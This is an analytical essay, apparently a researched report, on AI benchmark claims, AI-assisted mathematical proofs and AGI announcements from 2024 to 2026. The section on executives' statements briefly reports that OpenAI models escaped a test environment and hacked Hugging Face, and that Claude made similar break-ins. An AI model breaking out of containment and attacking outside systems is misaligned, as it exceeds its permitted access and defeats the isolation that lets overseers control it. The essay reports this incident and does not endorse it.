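FrontierMath is a benchmark made by Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress. It has several hundred problems, nearly all unpublished so that models cannot learn the answers. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate to graduate level and beyond, and Tier 4, which Epoch added in 2025, is meant to be as hard as research. According to Our World in Data, specialists might need hours or days for many of the problems. A model gets one point for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise. The answer must be something a computer can check, such as a large whole number, so the model does not have to prove anything.

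When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every other model scored below 2%. BusinessGhana quotes him as saying that OpenAI could get over 25% with o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings". OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch measured its score at about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that the model had done worse than OpenAI originally stated.

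Both figures can be right. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better software around the model, more computing power, or a different set of problems (180 instead of 290). The model had also changed. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released version cheaper and more useful in general. Chen had mentioned the heavy computing himself, but anyone who paid for o3 in April because of the December score got a model that scored less than half as high.

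Epoch had also been slow to explain OpenAI's part in the benchmark. It announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as the sponsor, because its contract required OpenAI's permission. It disclosed the partnership when OpenAI announced o3 that December. It did not explain until January 2025, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, that OpenAI owned 300 of the problems and could see the solutions, apart from 50 that Epoch was preparing to hold back. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know this, and Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

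A company that has the answers can train on them, even by accident. Epoch said in the discussion under the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on them. One reader offered to bet that OpenAI would refuse to put the agreement in writing. Romer wrote of "the collapse of Frontier Math" in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* and quoted Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who admitted that Epoch had not yet verified the 25%.

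Later tests give no sign that OpenAI's access inflated its scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its results on problems whose solutions OpenAI lacked. In Tiers 1 to 3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% and 55% respectively, the opposite of what cheating would produce. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the tests don't show whether access inflated the scores of o3, an earlier model.

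Errors in the benchmark itself probably distorted the scores more. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The next month Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Both of o3's scores came from the uncorrected set, in which a model could lose a point for a right answer.

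Even an exact score would have been hard to interpret. In the LessWrong post *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a former Olympiad silver medallist recalls that Glazer had expected o3 to win gold easily at the International Mathematical Olympiad because of the 25% score. He then tried o3-mini, a smaller model for which OpenAI reported 32%, on problems for Hungarian schoolchildren. One was to determine whether a grasshopper could visit every positive whole number exactly once while making a jump of every length exactly once. Five pupils had solved it, but o3-mini failed every time he tried. He suspected that problems with a numerical answer need less creativity than proofs. Glazer replied that OpenAI had let the model reason for much longer than users could, which may explain part of the gap.

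### The Berkeley meeting

Epoch offered mathematicians $7,500 for each Tier 4 problem that OpenAI's o4-mini, another reasoning model, could not solve. Epoch invited about 30 of them to Berkeley, California, for a weekend in May 2025 to complete the set.

Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* described the weekend as a "clandestine mathematical conclave" whose members had signed a nondisclosure agreement and could discuss the problems only on the messaging app Signal. Ken Ono, a number theorist and one of the judges, gave o4-mini what he considered a good PhD-level problem. The model searched the literature, practised on a simpler version, and had the right answer in about ten minutes. "That's what a scientist does. That's frightening", Ono said. He also said colleagues thought such models were "approaching mathematical genius". The article mentions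 that he was a freelance consultant for Epoch.

The claims became stronger as other outlets repeated the story. Live Science republished the article as *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*, and BroBible's *Artificial Intelligence Beat 30 Of The World’s Best Mathematicians* presented the meeting as a defeat for the mathematicians. They were writing exam questions to which they already knew the answers, not competing with the model to solve problems, and by Sunday evening they had ten questions that o4-mini could not answer.

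The meeting was not very secret either. Epoch AI gave the date, the city and the names of the five judges on a public website, *2025 FrontierMath Symposium* (2025). There it also thanked OpenAI for funding and disclosed OpenAI's access to the problems. The mathematician Asok (2025) adds in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* that Epoch had advertised the event on social media. The nondisclosure agreement covered only the problems.

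Asok also explains that when o4-mini "solved" a problem, participants who read its written reasoning sometimes found that it had reached the right number by solving a much simpler, related problem, which an examiner would fail a student for doing. The model found references well and handled standard calculations, but it showed no aptitude for geometry and could not draw a knot and manipulate the picture. In combinatorics, it got stuck on problems that needed several steps and some ingenuity, even when people gave it the right first steps. Stories of its successes also passed from group to group, which produced what Asok calls an echo effect.

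His account is compatible with Ono's. Ono worked in number theory, which has a large literature for a model to search, and o4-mini may well have been as impressive on his problem as he said. But he was describing his most striking case, and readers couldn't tell how typical it was. The ten unsolved questions don't show this either, because neither account gives the number of questions the mathematicians tried.

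Sceptics could misuse the numbers too. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that o4-mini scored 6.3% on the finished Tier 4 in July, the best score of any model. But Epoch had paid people to find problems that o4-mini could not solve, so its low score was partly a result of how Epoch built the test.

### An early medal and ten old solutions

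On 19 July 2025, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which fewer than 9% of human contestants achieve. Unlike FrontierMath, the Olympiad requires proofs. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*, reported that the organisers had asked AI companies to wait until 28 July before announcing results. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that one organiser had asked him only to wait until after the closing ceremony, and that the company had done so. OpenAI had former medallists, not the contest's judges, mark its proofs. The dispute was therefore about courtesy and who should mark the work, and gave no reason to think the solutions were wrong.

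A more serious mistake followed in October 2025, when Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems". Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left many hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. Bloom marked a problem as open if he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted the post.

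Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet", and Futurism's *Do the Math* compared this to a pupil copying homework. These descriptions undersell the result a little, since it is useful to find a forgotten paper that the keeper of the list has missed. But Weil had claimed something quite different, and he could have avoided the error by asking Bloom.

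Olson also took the blunder as a sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was "looking ever fuzzier". Her evidence didn't support this, because a careless post by an executive shows little about what the next models will be able to do. Seven months later, an OpenAI model settled the unit distance problem, a well-known Erdős problem that really was open. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a plane.

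### First Proof and the end of Tier 4

By then a group of mathematicians had begun to set their own exam for AI, called First Proof. They wanted to use the kind of problems that come up in research, with proofs as answers instead of numbers. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported on the second batch of ten problems in June. Paid experts met at Harvard for two days to mark the answers, and accepted a proof if it would have needed only minor revisions for publication in a journal.

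ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five of the ten problems right. The best system, built by researchers in Zurich and Aarhus, got six or seven. It used the same ChatGPT model but could switch to several others, including Claude and Gemini, for help when that model was stuck. Some attempts cost almost $1,000 and still produced a wrong answer. Many of the proofs lacked citations. "If it was a human, one might call it plagiarism", said Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers.

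The headline's "C–" was a fair mark for the systems that took part. The organisers admitted only publicly available models, and OpenAI was the only large company to enter. In a trial round in February, the companies' internal systems did far better than their public ones, so the June result probably understated what the companies could already do.

Scores on Tier 4 of FrontierMath rose quickly over the same period. GPT-5 Pro solved 13% in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% in 2026. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI rounded to 98% in its launch post. The last score is based on the corrected problems, so it is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but the corrections alone cannot explain such a large increase.

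Jay Pantone, who wrote two of the problems, judged the models' earlier answers valid but noticed that they had used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Proofs leave less room for such shortcuts, and by the autumn the companies were mostly announcing proofs.

### Two theorems about prime numbers

OpenAI released more than 700 results in October 2026, including the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The full Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Both are about prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves.

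Primes become rarer as numbers grow. Near a large number t, about one number in ln t is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. Adding up these densities gives an estimate, li(x), of π(x), the number of primes up to x. There are 78,498 primes up to a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high.

In 1859 the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann connected the size of this error to the zeta function, which takes complex numbers. A complex number has two coordinates, like a point on a map. Apart from some harmless cases at the negative even numbers, every point where the zeta function equals zero has a first coordinate between 0 and 1. Riemann's hypothesis is that for all these points it is exactly 1/2. If so, the estimate of the primes can never be far off. For every x from 2,657 upwards:

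|π(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln x / 8π

(The π on the right is the usual 3.14.) When x is a million, the formula guarantees an error below 550. If x has 100 digits, the error has about 50, so roughly the first half of the digits of the estimate are correct.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is weaker, requiring only that the first coordinate stays below some fixed number smaller than 1. If that number were 0.9, the error for a 100-digit x could have about 90 digits. But until October 2026 nobody could even rule out zeros whose first coordinates came closer and closer to 1. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said he had never expected to see a proof in his lifetime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. He added that when researchers analysed the proof, they found many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to combine.

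Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's model, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He chose the approach, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his expertise. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code instead of a conventional paper.

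The code is in Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura first developed at Microsoft in 2013 for proving that software works correctly, according to Computational Complexity (2026). Lean lets people write a proof as a program, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. The result of the check doesn't depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the program, or on how persuasive the argument sounds.

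The Lean and Mathlib communities verified the proof in a day (Mathlib is Lean's library of established mathematics). They confirmed that the theorem at the end was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof used no extra assumptions. They also ran several independent checkers on an export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs, in several languages, and a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others.

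News coverage of the proof was more careful than coverage of the Berkeley meeting. On the first day the Hindustan Times ran the headline *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, and it dropped the "may" only after the check. Mint still made a smaller error when it reported that Alpöge's work with AI had produced over 250,000 pages. He later apologised for a joke about that figure, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

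Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but nobody yet fully understands why. James Maynard of Oxford was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Brian Conrad, whose former student Alessandro Masullo had worked for nearly 12 years on a proof without AI, criticised Alpöge for releasing an argument he didn't fully understand, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). But publishing early let others start checking and studying the proof.

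### Who deserves the credit

A Lean check doesn't show whether an idea is new or who had it first. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced ten results by Astra, which it had not yet released. Its press release said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported that this was wrong for two of the most exciting problems.

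One proof concerns how tightly balls can be packed in spaces of 1,000 or more dimensions. Astra's proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator, but OpenAI's paper presented the argument as new. The other concerns groups, which are sets of mathematical objects that combine according to certain rules. Mathematicians had wondered whether simpler groups could always approximate a given group in a particular way. Astra combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019 to show that this is not always possible. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called Astra's argument "creative and at the same time elementary".

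Both theorems were new, but the claim that there had been no progress was false, and OpenAI reworded it. Miller accused the company of acting deliberately. The missing citation doesn't prove that, since language models often reproduce an argument without its source. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge blamed "the big PR machine" and thought that OpenAI's mathematicians had tried to credit people properly. His explanation fits the Erdős episode too, because both times the exaggeration was about novelty, and anyone who knew the field could have corrected it before publication.

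The next dispute was harder to settle. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof, which OpenAI had checked in Lean, showed that under these equations a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Whether this could happen was one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars.

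The evening before, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced that he and Alpöge had solved a related problem. He alleged that OpenAI had heard about their progress and then used the same method on the full problem. Sébastien Bubeck, who had led the "sparks" paper and now worked at OpenAI, denied that their work had influenced the company. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that, according to Bubeck, the model produced the proof over the weekend, after the date when Buckmaster thought the news had reached OpenAI. This timing fits both accounts. The method came from two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so OpenAI could have found it in the literature.

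Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised the wider problem of whether researchers can safely use a company's tools for unpublished work if that company may be competing with them. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster himself wrote that how much the models could now do was "a far bigger story" than his complaint.

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao was among them. They accepted that AI could solve major problems, but argued that companies were harming mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. Solving a problem, they said, is only a proxy for understanding it. The Riemann proof soon became a good example of this. Their objection doesn't weaken the proofs as evidence about AI,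 but it does mean counting solved problems is a poor way to measure how much mathematics has gained.

### The attempts that failed

Companies announce the problems that their models solve. Brown acknowledged in August that OpenAI had also tried "other major problems without success" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*), but OpenAI did not say how many. It put the cost of the ten results at $2,000, which would mean little if it excluded the cost of the failed attempts.

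In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tried to measure the success rate properly. Bloom chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting open questions on his site. Each model had one attempt at each question, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that, as of the beginning of September, Astra had solved two of the 68 and four other leading models had solved none.

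Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and more money, and it solved three more questions. Each successful attempt cost at most $1,384, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, and 172 attempts at other questions failed. If Epoch had announced only the five solutions and the cost of each, the work would have looked cheap and reliable.

The two solutions out of 68 were also a poor guide to later results. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the questions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in OpenAI's October release. Solutions to the benchmark also had to be written in Lean, which can take far more work than an ordinary proof. An OpenAI model's solution to the unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, because the Lean version had to prove a deep theorem that the written one could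 cite. A model could therefore have had the right idea but run out of money before finishing the Lean proof.

Mathematicians' own reports of using AI are evidence that doesn't depend on which successes a company publishes. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In 6% of the August preprints, mathematicians credited AI with a substantial part of the research.

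### Why correct proofs do not settle whether AGI is near

The errors in these announcements were mostly about credit, novelty and selection. A proof checker cannot detect such errors, but they affect what the results show about AI. If a model has combined two recent papers, it has worked less independently than the press release suggests. Readers also cannot tell how often a model succeeds if the company publishes ten successes and no failures.

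The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is less open to these objections. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could be catastrophic, pointed out that people had named the problem in advance as a warning sign, so nobody could say AI had just solved whichever famous problem turned out to be easy. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz quotes him as expecting the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Yudkowsky is right that the problem wasn't chosen after the fact. His prediction about other fields may also come true, but the proof is not direct evidence for it.

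Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models' problem-solving ability doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that they could solve the hardest problems yet struggle to plan a wedding. The industry has bet heavily on the opposite view. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* reports that AI companies have come to see proving theorems as a step towards more general reasoning.

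By most definitions, being superb at mathematics isn't enough for AGI. Mathematics accounts for a tenth of the score on the ten-ability scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, and for only a small part of the economically valuable work in OpenAI's Charter. But the proofs may show that the missing abilities are closer than they seemed. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Willison (2025), listed problems that might be stopping AI from doing good research by itself, such as long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards. He thought the same problems kept AI from doing many other jobs, and added that some might be solved soon.

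The proof stays consistent across 17 million lines of code, which is strong evidence that consistency is much less of an obstacle than it was. It is weaker evidence about planning, because Alpöge chose the direction, and weakest about unclear rewards. A model can use Lean to check whether a proof is correct and try again until it succeeds, but a teacher, a manager or a nurse has no comparable way to check their work. To find out whether AI can do such work, researchers have to test it on tasks where success is slow and expensive to judge.

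## Two OpenAI launches, GPT-5 in 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026

A general-purpose chatbot comes with claims about almost every kind of work, and nobody can check most of them on release day. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people concluded that AI progress was stalling. Thirteen months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president told reporters that the AGI era had begun.

### GPT-5 and the "hype correction"

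People had been waiting for GPT-5 since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. At the launch, Altman compared talking to GPT-5 with talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. Many users were disappointed. OpenAI had removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, whose manner a lot of people liked. It restored GPT-4o for paying customers after users protested. On the first day, a fault in the software that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model also made GPT-5 seem worse than it was.

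Marcus had predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming. In an October 2025 keynote at the Royal Society in London, he said that Altman had campaigned for the model for three years and that "when it came out, it was just okay". R&D World, which reported the talk, thought this was charitable, given the backlash. Marcus also said that the link between more computing power and better models was only an observed pattern, like Moore's law, and that it had begun to weaken. Richard Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" argued that brute computing power always wins, publicly praised him for seeing the limits of language models.

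Journalists were also changing their tone. MIT Technology Review published a set of articles called "Hype Correction", its term for lowering expectations about AI. In its Online Journalism Awards entry, *Hype Correction*, the magazine recalls that people were starting to have doubts in 2025 and that there was talk of a bubble. One reporter examined Altman's statements, and another asked whether programmers worked faster with AI. A third looked at the idea that ChatGPT would replace lawyers because it could pass the bar exam, and concluded that it would not do so yet, "and maybe not ever".

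The critics were right about the launch. Altman's comparison of GPT-5 with an expert was hype, since the model scored only 57% on the ten-ability test, which takes a well-educated adult as its standard. Marcus's impression that the old method was fading also had some basis, since OpenAI's later figures suggest that pre-training hardly improved its main models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

A single launch is a poor guide to a trend. A company decides which model gets the next whole number, and OpenAI had released o3 only four months before GPT-5, so users had already seen much of the improvement. GPT-5 looked like a large advance over GPT-4, which had scored less than half as much on the ten-ability test, but the advance seemed small compared with o3 or with what Altman had led people to expect.

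Progress in 2026 showed that the talk of a stall was wrong. Astra solved nearly every problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where GPT-5 Pro had solved about one in eight. Scaling was still working, too. OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark said Astra was the company's largest training run and the first to use more than 100,000 of the chips at its Texas site. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that Clark believed Astra improved on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by more than Sol had improved on earlier ones. Clark was relying on OpenAI's internal tests, but some public results also show a very large jump.

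### The exchange in *Nature*

While some people still talked about a stall, others argued that AGI already existed. Four UC San Diego academics, Chen and colleagues, made this case in *Nature* in early 2026. According to their critics, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, they relied largely on how well language models perform on tests. One piece of evidence was that models had passed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart.

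Quattrociocchi and colleagues reply that people can game such tests. Their example is Eugene Goostman, a much simpler chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old boy and fooled some of its judges. Developers also train models on material that closely resembles popular benchmarks. In medicine, researchers found that models could still answer correctly when questions lacked key information, yet became unreliable after small changes to the questions.

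They also argue that the right behaviour can come from the wrong process. Psychologists have trained pigeons to pick out photographs that contain people, and the pigeons could do this with new photographs, but that doesn't show that they can reason flexibly about anything else. In another study, language models and people often agreed about which news sources were reliable, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers.

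The news study is useful because the difference in process changed what the models did, and a confident answer without evidence will sometimes be wrong. The general argument about process is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the standard that others have abandoned, but that definition depends only on how much reward an agent obtains, whatever process it uses.

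Their economic evidence was also weaker than it looked. They cited studies from 2023 to argue that even the best systems could reliably do only a small part of a typical job, but models had improved a great deal since then. They also cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI automation would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, a forecast that depends on how quickly companies adopt AI as well as on what AI can do.

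Still, the burden of proof was on Chen and colleagues, and the Turing test provides little evidence for their claim. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the Turing test "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence" in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*.

### What executives said between March and August

Company leaders used looser standards than the academics did. In March, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already arrived. He meant an AI agent that creates an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents could build a company like Nvidia. Huang's claim may have been true by his own definition, but few people who saw only the claim would have guessed that definition.

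Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more cautious that spring. R&D World reported that he said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He thought it would still be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. That standard is more useful than most of the year's statements because researchers can test a system against it.

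By the summer, some leaders had started talking about the "singularity", the point after which people can no longer predict or control technological change. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that the industry was in the foothills of the singularity, according to Business Standard. Musk and Altman suggested that AI might already have reached it.

In a post on X, Musk pointed to AI systems that had solved open mathematical problems and broken into other organisations' computers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic reported similar break-ins by Claude at the end of the month. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that the companies had failed to isolate their tests properly and that the break-ins were not evidence of a singularity.

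Crowcroft's explanation accounts for why the models could get out, but not for why they could find and use a way out when earlier models couldn't. Musk's examples show that AI had become more capable and harder to contain, but not that progress had become unpredictable. Seth added that a steadily accelerating curve looks flat behind and steep ahead from every point, so people living through such growth will always feel that they have reached the turning point.

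Some of the sceptics' standards were just as debatable. Marcus called the singularity claim "laughable" and pointed to ten tasks he had devised with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. An AI would have to match the best human experts at tasks such as writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Hardly anyone could do even two of the ten, so the list is closer to a test for superintelligence than for AGI. In late July, the best model had scored only 30.2% on the ARC-AGI-3 test, according to the same Live Science article, but Astra doubled that score within six weeks.

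### Brockman's words and the headlines

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. In its launch post, OpenAI calls Astra the world's most intelligent model and describes at length how it operates software and handles office work, but doesn't claim that it is AGI. Business Standard also noted that OpenAI had made no formal claim that Astra was AGI.

Brockman made the claim at a press briefing the same day. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said "it's not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". If people looked back in a couple of years and asked when AGI was created, he said, "I think it might be about this model". A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".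 In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes several of these remarks from The New Stack's report.

According to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era."

Days earlier, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, as Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) and the Hindustan Times reported. That made it awkward for Brockman, the company's president, to announce AGI's arrival. Siegler concluded that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term because nobody could agree on any other meaning.

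In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said OpenAI had originally expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that it hadn't happened that way. He thought AI was about to cross most people's threshold for AGI, saying "maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model". This is a reasonable description of gradual progress, but the claim is almost impossible to refute because it covers three models and lets each listener choose the definition.

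The headlines differed in how much of Brockman's statement they preserved. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) quoted him accurately but attributed his words to the company, although he had avoided declaring AGI on its behalf. The article itself made clear that this was his personal belief. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) named the right speaker and fairly summarized his "we're there", but readers had to open the article to learn that he had left the question to others.

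Android Authority's full headline, which included the words "one of its founders thinks AGI is here", was the closest to the briefing. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) had a headline about the model's ability to use a computer and left AGI for the article itself. This was sensible, because Brockman had presented computer use as the new feature. Siegler had expected every headline to be "Welcome to the AGI era", and many were. Brockman had closed with that line and could surely have foreseen the headlines.

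Four days later Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. Brockman shared the post and again allowed that AGI might be "this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today. Marcus objected that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition, and compared this to a company taking over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Huang also had a commercial interest in the claim, because Nvidia is OpenAI's preferred supplier of chips.

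### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

Much of the argument about Astra concerned ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize introduced in March 2026 as the successor to its coloured-grid puzzles. It consists of small turn-based games that are new to the player and come with no explanation of the controls, rules or aim. A model receives each frame as text, chooses an action and sees what changes. In one game, a maze with guards and moving patrols, the player has to discover what the guards do as well as find the way through. ARC Prize wanted to test whether a system could explore, work out the game's rules and goal, and carry out a plan.

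The score also depends on efficiency. About 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, tried the games. For each level, ARC Prize set the human baseline at the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. Although people can solve all the games, OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average tester scored 48%.

Before Astra, OpenAI's models had done very badly, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI blamed much of this on the harness, the software around the model. The standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

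OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from one action to the next and summarised a long history instead of losing the beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize tested Astra both ways on games that it does not release to the public. In its standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's two settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort:

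| Reasoning effort | Score, standard setup | Score, OpenAI's settings | Approximate cost, standard setup | Approximate cost, OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
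| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two famous scores, 99.9% and 62.7%, therefore come from different effort levels as well as different setups. At maximum effort, the setup alone changed the score by about 36 percentage points. OpenAI's settings also cost less, presumably because Astra didn't have to repeat earlier reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, so preserving long chains of reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole difference. How each setup handles the history of the game may also matter.

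There is a good case for each setup. In the standard setup, ARC Prize gives every company's model the same minimal interface so that people can compare the models fairly. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. OpenAI replies that it trains its models to keep their reasoning, and that they do so in its products, so a test that deletes the reasoning measures something no customer would use. People also remember their plan from one move to the next. Brockman made a related point to Stratechery, saying that it matters little whether a system remembers through its internal structure or written notes, as long as it can learn and adapt.

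Live Science described OpenAI's setup as inaccessible to rival developers, whereas The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the setup relies on documented features available to any developer. Both can be right, since developers can use these features with OpenAI's models, but Anthropic can't run Claude through them. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of score, clearly labeled.

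The more serious problem was OpenAI's launch table, which put Astra's 99.9% next to Sol's 7.8% and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, although the two lower scores came from the standard setup. A footnote said that Astra had used different settings. Many news outlets repeated the comparison, including The Next Web, as it later admitted. Forlini's article needed a clarification the next day. Reporters could have avoided this, because ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day. Buntz (2026) put both results in the headline *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

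The correct comparison is in the standard setup, where the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, still an enormous improvement. The Next Web's headline exaggerates in the other direction. Sol had reached only 38.3% on the public games with similar settings, so the model must have accounted for much of the difference. The Next Web also wrote that OpenAI declared the AGI era because of the 99.9% score, but Brockman had given at least as much weight to computer use.

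In August, Nvidia researchers gave a better example of what a harness can do. They added software for memory and tools to Claude Opus 5, and the system completed every level of the public games. Without that software, the model had scored about 30% on the hidden games.

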